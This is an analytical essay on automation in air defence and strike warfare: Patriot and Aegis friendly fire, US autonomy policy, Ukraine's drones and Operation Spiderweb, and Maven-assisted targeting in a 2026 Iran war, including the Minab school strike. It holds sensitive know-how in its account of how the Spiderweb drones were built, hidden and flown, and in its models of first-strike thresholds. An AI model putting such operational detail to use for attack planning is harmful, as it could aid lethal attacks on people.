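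Suppose that a classifier recognises every enemy missile but mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, roughly the ratio in 2003, the classifier would give four false alarms for every real missile, so a missile icon would be right only 20% of the time. In a heavy attack, with ten friendly flights for each missile, the icon would be right 99% of the time. Trusting the screen would therefore be sensible in a heavy attack but dangerous when missiles are as rare as they were in 2003.

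The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and AWACS radar aircraft could not reliably exchange and match tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

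Hawley traces the problem back through 25 years of upgrades. As the Army added automation, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but training still consisted of "rote drills". Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this, and the Army did not teach crews about it. Both assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test checked whether they could. Hawley studies how people work with machines, which may incline him towards this explanation, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions.

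The Army then tried new software and a larger command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the trial in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required performance, and friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. But the request to release the software largely ignored these problems.

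### Later losses and the postponed update

Aegis ships have made comparable mistakes. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a CENTCOM statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Another missile passed close enough to a second jet to shake it before falling into the sea, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The carrier group had entered the Red Sea a week before and had first attacked the Houthis in Yemen only hours earlier. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

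CENTCOM has also attributed losses in the 2026 war with Iran to friendly fire. On 1 March, American time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. On 4 December an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). These findings establish who fired, but not whether an autonomy setting played any part.

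A country that strikes first makes such accidents more likely, because many of its own aircraft are returning just when the enemy has a reason to launch missiles. Both of the aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003 were on their way back. Planners should therefore subtract something for friendly fire when they estimate the gain from striking first (F). The direct losses would probably be small, judging by two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. The indirect losses could be larger if crews who fear another accident choose a slower setting and let more enemy missiles through.

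Captains face a similar choice about software. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, one captain postponed an AI-based update. Steckler thinks this was because the Navy had not provided the doctrine and training that would have justified trusting it. Crews in the Patriot trial struggled with new software that their training had not prepared them for, which suggests that the captain's caution was reasonable. THAAD, another American missile defence system, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. But postponing an update may also delay the fix for a fault that then causes an accident.

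### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration last revised in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but the directive does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before units receive them.

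The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from that review. They may select and attack targets on their own to protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or saturating attacks, provided the targets are objects, not people. Aegis and Patriot do this kind of work in automatic mode. The argument for the exemption is that an incoming missile may leave no time to ask permission, while a supervisor can still stop the system if it makes a mistake. The 2003 losses cast doubt on the supervisor's ability to do so, because the crews and the command centre did not recognise the mistakes in time.

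Steckler calls the wording "loose by design" because it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defends it because it can cover every kind of system and still hold people responsible. A looser phrase suits a weapon like Aegis, which a captain may reasonably run on manual in the morning and on automatic in the afternoon, but it gives the captain little help in deciding when to switch.

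Experts also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them. The Trump administration kept the Pentagon's 2023 directive but required an update by September 2026. No revised directive appeared to be public by early December, so crews presumably still work under the 2023 text.

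### Why allies can read the same data differently

A shared directive would not bind allies. Officials at the Sigonella naval air station in Italy acknowledged to Kreps that NATO members are introducing AI-enabled systems with different confidence thresholds and rules for use (*AI on the Frontline*, 2025). A confidence threshold is the minimum level of confidence the software must assign to an answer before a crew acts on it. Kreps imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the software recommends it and the other waits for a person to review the recommendation, so they miss the moment for a joint strike.

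Neither team need be making a mistake. Let p be the chance that a track is an enemy missile, M the loss if a missile gets through, and A the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If firing reliably stops a missile, holding fire costs pM on average and firing costs (1 − p)A. Firing is better when

p > A / (A + M).

An ally guarding a crowded base might consider a missile hit four times as bad as a lost aircraft, and so fire when the chance of a missile is above 20%. Another, guarding an isolated radar under a busy flight path, might reverse the ratio, which raises the threshold to 80%. If the software estimates a 60% chance of a missile, the first ally fires and the second waits.

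A pilot who crosses from one ally's sector into the other's would therefore face a different risk even if the aircraft behaved the same way. Kreps proposes common rules, under which a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium-confidence one would go to a person and a low-confidence one would require more data. In exercises, allies could give several units the same data to see where their responses differ. Common rules would make allies more predictable to one another, but at least one of them would have to accept a threshold that it considers wrong for its situation.

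### Whether a person at the console amounts to control

Kahn thinks that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. People under stress may accept whatever the machine recommends, and sometimes the machine is better. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Tornado loss supports Kahn's view, since a person wrongly decided to fire. So does the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Kreps notes that investigators concluded Aegis had performed as designed and its operators had misread ambiguous signals.

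Hawley and the Defense Science Board agree that a person's presence is not enough, but they want operators to have more control. Hawley considers supervision effective only if soldiers make the final decision and do not simply accept the computer's recommendation. That requires crews who understand how the software fails, and such crews are harder to provide than a firing button.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that the degree of human control should depend on the surroundings. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and in 2009 authorised fire at the wrong location after every source of information had indicated that the enemy was there. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in "structured airspace", where objects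 are easier to tell apart. Kuwait in 2003 complicates that distinction, because a Patriot crew there mistook a jet for a missile even though the airspace had published routes, heights and identification codes.

Kahn also expects militaries to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when a ship runs aground. After White's death in 2003, though, CENTCOM took more than 20 months to release its report and decided against disciplinary action, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father did not want the crews punished, which seems fair given how the Army had trained them. But with the causes divided among programmers, trainers, planners and commanders, nobody else was held responsible either.

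A console operator has control only if they could realistically reach a different decision from the computer's. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked the training and the wider air picture that might have given them a reason to do so. The same test applies to officers who approve large numbers of targets suggested by software. Giving a crew more time and more checks would make their control more real, but would slow their reactions to the kind of missiles that Patriot stopped reliably in 2003.

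### What an opponent can observe

A rival can locate Patriot launchers and Aegis ships by satellite and pick up their radars with its receivers, but these sensors cannot show which autonomy setting the crew has chosen, which IFF codes it has loaded or whether its captain has postponed an update. The autonomy setting can still affect whether the rival strikes. Suppose an attacker values striking first (F) at 0.6 if the defending batteries wait for human approval and at 0.4 if they fire automatically, and values being struck first (S) at 0.2. Its strike threshold is then 50% if the batteries wait for approval and 75% if they fire automatically. If the attacker thinks the two settings equally likely, F averages 0.5 and the threshold is 62.5%.

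The defender could announce that its batteries are in automatic mode, hoping to make the attacker less willing to strike. The announcement would also give airlines and neighbouring air forces good reason to keep their aircraft away. The attacker could not easily verify the claim. Even a spy in the control van could report only the current setting, which the crew could change before the first missile arrived.

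## Ukraine's front line and the 2025 attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, in an attack known as Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of the bases more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Russia lost long-range bombers, even though its commanders knew this kind of drone well. Russia and Ukraine have fought every day since February 2022, so each should be able to judge the other's forces better than most rivals can.

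### The front line in late 2026

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and by early 2026 it increasingly relied on machines to hold its front line, according to Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026). These machines, mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones, work alongside artillery and Soviet-era armour. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera, and Steckler considers most of them only as effective as their pilots. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year.

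Ground robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 203,000 such missions in 2026, or at least 550 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It*. Some robots also fight. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a five-man Russian squad that got behind Ukrainian lines north of Dobropillya and occupied a few small buildings. Drone operators killed the squad with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns. People controlled all five machines, and no Ukrainian infantry took part. In Operation Vivaldi, ground robots broke into Russian positions to clear the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026).

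A few robots now drive themselves. The manufacturer Tencore says its software drove ground robots along a 17-hour front-line route, and calls this the world's first such operation. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) notes that the company had earlier called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first. A robot that can drive itself for 17 hours could spare an operator most of a day's work without choosing any targets.

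The software that connects these machines changes quickly. Ukraine's Delta system combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, and its developers add features while units are using it in combat. Updates arrive in days rather than months, according to Kreps. Training can fall behind at that pace, and a Russian intelligence estimate of how fast Ukraine finds targets may be out of date within weeks.

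### Jamming, fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot. Jammers can cut the link or block satellite navigation, and the signal also fades when the drone drops below the radio horizon, as it often does near its target. Some units have replaced the radio with a cable to the pilot, while others let software finish the flight.

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. It has no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can call off the attack until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Some Ukrainian leaders at first resisted fibre-optic drones because they seemed low-tech, the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska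 told Steckler, and Russia gained an early lead.

Terminal guidance, or "last mile" software, keeps a drone flying towards the target its pilot chose if its link to the pilot fails. Russian forces recorded this when they intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video feed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 each. A March 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%.

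Suppose a drone costs $700 and has a 15% chance of reaching its target. Ukraine then needs an average of almost seven flights, costing about $4,700, to get one drone to its target. A $300 module that raises the chance to 75% cuts this to about 1.3 flights and $1,300. Needing fewer pilots matters at least as much as saving money, because a pilot who makes 20 flights gets 15 drones to their targets instead of three. A drone that reaches its target may still not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the precision of these strikes remains low.

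| Type of drone | Link to the pilot | Final approach | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | Radio | The pilot steers | Jamming; weak signal near the ground |
| Fibre-optic | Cable | The pilot steers and can call off the attack | Limited cable length; breakage |
| Terminal guidance | Radio, until the link fails | Software steers towards the target the pilot chose | Decoys; low precision |

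Jamming has therefore led Ukraine to use both more autonomy and more cable. The cable is still useful because software cannot fully replace the pilot. Small onboard computers struggle to tell a working vehicle from a wreck, and both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys. Navigation by camera works best for aircraft high enough to compare the ground with satellite images, which low-flying FPV drones cannot do. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes.

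Russia is also trying to have each pilot control more drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in Russia's defence industry told the news agency TASS that Russian forces had tested, in combat, AI that lets one operator control several FPV drones. The operator switches between the drones, so Russia would need fewer pilots but would still need some.

Using several types of drone also protects an army against common-cause failure. A better jammer might stop every radio-controlled drone in a sector but would not affect those controlled by fibre-optic cable. A convincing decoy tank might fool every guidance module that runs the same recognition model, while a pilot watching video sent over a cable might notice that it was plywood. An attacker who can defeat one type of drone should therefore not assume that the same method will work against the whole force.

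### How the drones reached the air bases

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) spent about 18 months preparing Operation Spiderweb. Its agents smuggled around 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia and hid the drones in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, explains that the drones lay beneath a false top, which an inspector could have found only with careful measurements or an X-ray machine.

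The SBU recruited Russian drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, and told them when and where to park, mostly at filling stations and quiet roadsides near the bases. Ukraine had withdrawn its agents from Russia before the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. The bases had Pantsir and S-300 air defences, but the flight was too short and low for them to react. The empty trucks then blew up, which made it harder for Russia to study the equipment.

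The drones attacked four bases. Olenya, in the Arctic, is about 1,900 km from Ukraine, and Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km away. Dyagilevo is about 470 km away and Ivanovo about 700 km. A fifth attack, on the Ukrainka base in the Far East, failed because the truck accidentally caught fire, according to BlackSeaNews (2026), citing The Moscow Times.

### What the pilots and the software did

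President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said each of the 117 drones had its own pilot (Euronews, 2025). The pilots were far away and probably controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks. CSIS describes a drone with a camera, a mobile modem, a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi, and ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists. Video and commands arrive late over a mobile network, so a pilot trying to balance the drone by hand would keep correcting errors that had already changed. ArduPilot kept the drone level and on course between commands.

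Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops autonomous drones, concludes from the videos that the autopilot flew each drone to a set point near the aircraft and a pilot then took over. The drones flew at about 10 metres per second, though their frames could manage 40, and one landed gently on a bomber's wing. They also took off at intervals, whereas an autonomous attack could have launched 20 at once and given the guards no time to respond. In 2026 the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* described the 117 drones as attacking "simultaneously". The four bases may have been attacked at the same time, but the videos show intervals between launches.

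According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, some drones lost their signal and then used AI to follow a planned route, and the warhead went off automatically on contact with the target. Following a stored route does not require AI. Autopilot software such as ArduPilot can do it without recognising anything, so the agency may have been calling an ordinary autopilot AI.

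AI may have helped more with aiming. Ukraine has old Soviet bombers in its museums, and planners studied them to find weak points such as fuel tanks and the pylons that hold missiles under the wings. CSIS thinks they probably also used the aircraft to train image-recognition software, but there is no public confirmation that the software carried out any attack by itself. A human was in the loop for most of the operation. A drone that lost its link and kept going was closer to a cruise missile, because people had chosen its destination but could no longer stop it.

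### How many aircraft Ukraine hit

Ukraine said in June 2025 that it had hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair. By the first anniversary, the Security Service of Ukraine described all 41 as "destroyed", without explaining the change. Russia has officially acknowledged 11 losses, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026). Outside counts fall between the two. Weaver gave a confirmed minimum of 13 aircraft within days of the attack. Satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed, and drone footage showed up to 23, according to a June 2025 report listed in The Insider's *Less than half of Russia's prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers* (2026).

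| Source of the figure | Aircraft | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine, 2025 | 41 | Hit, most of them beyond repair |
| Security Service of Ukraine, 2026 | 41 | Destroyed |
| Weaver, June 2025 | 13 | Confirmed minimum: eight Tu-95s, four Tu-22M3s and one transport |
| The Insider, June 2025 | 15, or up to 23 | Destroyed in satellite images, or shown in drone footage |
| Russian officials | 11 | Losses admitted |

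Part of the gap comes from the difference between hitting an aircraft and destroying it. An FPV drone carries a small charge that can disable a bomber without leaving damage visible in satellite images. Ukraine's figure of 41 could therefore be roughly right for aircraft hit, but outside evidence does not support it as the number destroyed.

Losses of the Tu-95MS, a propeller-driven bomber that launches cruise missiles, are the best documented. The Ukrainian open-source project AviVector counts seven destroyed in the attack, four at Olenya and three at Belaya, and one damaged. The total of eight matches Weaver's early figure. The defence-intelligence firm Janes also found four destroyed Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya in radar images taken two days after the attack. The drone footage shows a cruise missile under the wing of one Tu-95MS, so at least one of Ukraine's targets was in active use.

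The two sides' estimates of the damage are even further apart, with Ukraine putting it at $7 billion and Russia at $26 million. Using each side's own count, Ukraine's estimate works out to about $170 million per aircraft and Russia's to about $2.4 million. Neither figure is very informative, because nobody makes these bombers any more and Russia could not buy replacements.

### What a comparison on paper would have predicted

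A planner comparing the two air forces in May 2025 would have seen little danger to Russia's bombers. Russia had started the war with around 110 Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, according to the think tank CEPA, and had lost at least five in more than three years of fighting. Ukraine had no comparable bombers, and its huge numbers of FPV drones could fly only a tiny fraction of the distance to Olenya or Belaya. From the earlier trend, the planner would have predicted the loss of one or two bombers a year. Even by Weaver's minimum estimate, Russia lost 12 in a day, about an eighth of his estimate of the two fleets.

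The planner could have had accurate figures for the drones' range and still made the mistake of measuring it from Ukrainian territory, when the drones actually took off from a Russian roadside. More accurate inventories of both air forces would not have corrected this mistake.

A comparison on paper would also have overstated the Russian fleet. Russia had 55 Tu-95MS bombers at the start of the full-scale invasion, but only 24 were operational in October 2026, according to AviVector's analysis of satellite images, reported by The Insider. Operation Spiderweb accounts for only eight of the other 31. Another 19 were inactive or withdrawn, two had been destroyed in later attacks, one had crashed and one had been damaged in 2022. Analysts can sometimes identify an unusable bomber from above by its missing propellers, but they can't see drones hidden inside a truck.

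### Whether the attack could work again

*Ukraine's Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (American University, 2025) argues that the attack gives weaker countries a lasting advantage, and calls the operation a blueprint for smaller militaries facing an enemy that can launch airstrikes from far behind the front. The price of the drones supports this view, since all 117 cost less than $120,000 in total, at $600 to $1,000 each. Weaver also considers the attack repeatable, because a drone can lie switched off within 10 km of a base for days or weeks after the person who hid it has left. Searching every container is not feasible in a country whose ports alone handle more than six million container units a year.

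Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes much of the attack's success to surprise. The drones were cheap, but the operation took 18 months and relied on a smuggling network, trucks, unsuspecting drivers and a working Russian phone network. The attack gave Russia reason to interfere with all of these, and reports of truck searches and large traffic jams followed within days. Russia could also switch off mobile service around a base, although each false alarm would disrupt life nearby.

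More autonomy could get around some of these defences. Weaver thinks that a drone able to identify bombers on its own would need no phone network, and that a fixed-wing version might fly 50 km, so the truck could park much farther away. A drone flying at 100 km an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. Having so little time to react would push the guards towards automatic guns and the kind of identification errors that Patriot made in 2003. As of December 2026, this is still mostly an argument about what Ukraine could do next.

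The later record better supports the view that the surprise worked once. By AviVector's count, Ukraine destroyed seven Tu-95MS bombers on 1 June 2025 and only two in the following 18 months. Both of the later losses were at Engels-2, one of the type's main bases before the war, and neither aircraft had propellers. They might have supplied spare parts or returned to service later, but they were not being used in attacks when Ukraine hit them.

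Ukraine used a different method for those two bombers. Its MICH-2000 drones can fly about 2,000 km, and Engels is roughly 800 km from Ukrainian-held territory, so operators could send them around the densest air defences. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said that Russia could no longer protect any one site as heavily as before. Unlike Spiderweb, such attacks do not depend on a secret that Russia has since discovered. Newdick (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* that Ukraine's security service also claimed to have struck at least 15 aircraft on airfields during 2025. This total must exclude the 41 claimed for Spiderweb, which suggests that Ukraine kept hitting parked aircraft by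 other means.

### Russia's move to the Far East

Russia protected its bombers mainly by moving them. By November 2026 it had gathered 37 Tu-95MS bombers and ten larger Tu-160Ms at Ukrainka, about 6,000 km from the Ukrainian border, and had no Tu-95MS left at Engels. Experts cited in 24 Канал's *Проще пролететь 5400 километров* (2026) said that flying the extra distance was easier for Russia than finishing the hangars at Engels.

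The move, prompted by Operation Spiderweb and the later raids on Engels, has made each attack on Ukraine more expensive because bombers have to cross Russia and stop at Olenya on the way. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksandr Musiienko estimates that this adds 6,000 to 8,000 km to each round trip and expects it to wear out the old engines faster, according to 24 Канал's *Собрали целых 47 бомбардировщиков* (2026). But the attacks have continued. On 30 July 2026, six Tu-95MS bombers took off from Olenya to strike Ukrainian towns, according to Staalesen's *Bombers from Kola Peninsula brought death to Ukrainian towns* (2026).

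Ukrainka is well beyond the range of the MICH-2000, but distance did not protect Belaya from drones launched from a truck. Ukrainka may have escaped attack in 2025 only because of an accidental fire. In November, BlackSeaNews reported that the bombers at Ukrainka were standing in the open and included 22 of the 24 operational Tu-95MS aircraft. Russia has made its bombers harder to reach from Ukraine, but a second successful smuggling operation could do more damage than the first. The bombers also carry nuclear weapons, so the danger extends beyond the war in Ukraine.

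### How secrecy affects the strike threshold

Ukraine was already at war in June 2025, so it did not have to decide whether to start one. A government in a crisis would have to decide, and its choice would depend heavily on whether the enemy had prepared for its method of attack. Suppose that striking first (F) is worth 0.8 against an unprepared enemy and 0.4 against a prepared one, and that being struck first (S) is worth 0.2. If the government is 90% sure that the enemy is unprepared, F averages 0.76 and the strike threshold is 30%. If the method then becomes widely known and the government, with the same drones, is only 25% sure, F falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 62.5%.

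The need for secrecy can also push the attacker to strike sooner. Once the trucks are in place, a driver, a policeman or a fire could expose them on any day. If that risk lowers the value of continued peace from 1 to 0.9, the 30% threshold drops to 20%. A government that had hidden drones near its rival's bases as a precaution would then have a reason to use them before they were found.

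## The 2026 war with Iran, a new targeting system on an existing strike force

The American attack on Iran depended on handling a very large number of targets quickly, whereas Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers had depended on a secret route to a few dozen known targets. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Most of the weapons were familiar. Destroyers fired Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the Navy has had since the 1980s, and the F-15E fighters in the region were also a 1980s design. A few weapons were new, such as the LUCAS drone, but the larger change was in the software that helped staff decide what to hit.

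### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main decision-support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir says the system's number of users has doubled every six months, which implies about 80,000 by spring 2026.

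Before Maven, analysts gathered intelligence from many separate systems, some of it on paper. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Maven puts the data on one map. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources, and the number has risen since.

A Maven user sees a possible target inside a yellow box on a satellite image or live video, checks the label and selects it. Maven then proposes aircraft or missiles that could attack the target and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next. Maven covers the whole kill chain without replacing any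 of the ships or aircraft in it.

The best public measure of Maven's effect comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a team of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises are therefore better evidence that Maven reduces the staff needed for targeting than that it caused the tenfold rise in targets that CSIS attributes to it in Iran.

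### What computer vision and Claude added

Computer vision does the first search. A neural network trained on images detects and classifies people, vehicles and equipment and records their locations, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Analysts need this help because there are so many images. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would take 85 years to look through a single day's images from its satellites.

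Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Maven has improved a great deal since, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in Iran.

Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, works with text and the results of the visual search. Staff can question it in ordinary language, give it documents to read and ask it for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Analysts cannot check an interpretation of intentions by looking at a photograph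 again, as they can when the system identifies a truck, because a camera cannot record intentions.

Press reports do not clearly separate Claude's work from Maven's. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Another Decoder article said that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, close to the number American forces struck. Defense One cautioned against treating Claude as the targeting system, since it is one component of a larger system.

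Because Maven depended on one model, a contract dispute could have weakened targeting staffs everywhere at once, even with every aircraft in working order. Claude powered all of Maven's language functions in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon's Emil Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another model on classified networks.

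### Targets processed and targets struck

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. That means a rise from just under 100 targets a day to about 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with language models.

American forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, or about 340 a day. After the first day's 1,000, the average was nearer 320. The 5,000 is an estimate of how many targets a staff could process in a day, while the 13,000 is a count of targets American forces hit. Faster software does not let a destroyer carry more missiles or shorten the time an F-15E needs between flights, so a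 mostly older force may be able to use only a small part of the software's capacity.

Processing 5,000 targets a day means one every 17 seconds, day and night. The time available for each target depends on how many people share the work. In the table, each target needs one review, and staff work eight-hour shifts.

| Targets per day | One reviewer on duty at all times | Team of 20 | Staff needed for 30 minutes per target |
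|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (average struck) | 4.2 minutes | 28 minutes | 22 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 9.6 minutes | 63 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 313 |

A team of 20 could therefore review each target properly at the war's average pace, but not at the claimed capacity. With the 2,000 people of the 2003 cell, each of 5,000 targets could get more than three hours of staff time. Needing fewer staff and handling more targets are both attractions of Maven, but a commander who takes full advantage of both gives up most of the time for review.

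These figures are averages, and planners can review fixed targets long before a war. They can discard weak candidates quickly and spend longer on the few hundred they mean to strike. But the number of errors still grows with the number of strikes. If 1% of approved targets are wrong, 100 strikes a day would produce one mistake a day, and 5,000 would produce 50. To make only one mistake a day at 5,000 strikes, the error rate would have to fall to 0.02%.

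### The school in Minab

At around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, during school hours, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no final death toll. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

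The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Just Security reported that a preliminary American inquiry found US forces likely responsible and traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target. Munitions experts found that fragments in photographs were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have that missile. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it.

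The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound in 2013 and a fence between them by 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

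In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. In a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission described the mental element as recklessness because the United States had not done enough to verify what the building was. It did not find that the Americans knew they were attacking a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

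Other claims come from anonymous officials. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that two sources told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about the intelligence out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist looked at the Minab site before the launch.

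Accounts of the part AI played have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people alone. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that there had been too much trust in Maven. Staff had entered the site into the system with other candidate targets, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

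These accounts can be reconciled. People made the record and failed to correct it, Maven passed it on, and other people assumed somebody had checked it because it was on the list. None of the accounts identifies which part of Maven handled the record, so there is no public evidence that Claude selected the school. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

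Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, some of which they have reportedly caught. Software that compared the old record with a recent image might have prevented the strike on the school. The case is therefore a good argument against using AI to add targets before using it to check them, but not against all use of AI in targeting.

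### The defence of the procedures and the critics' case

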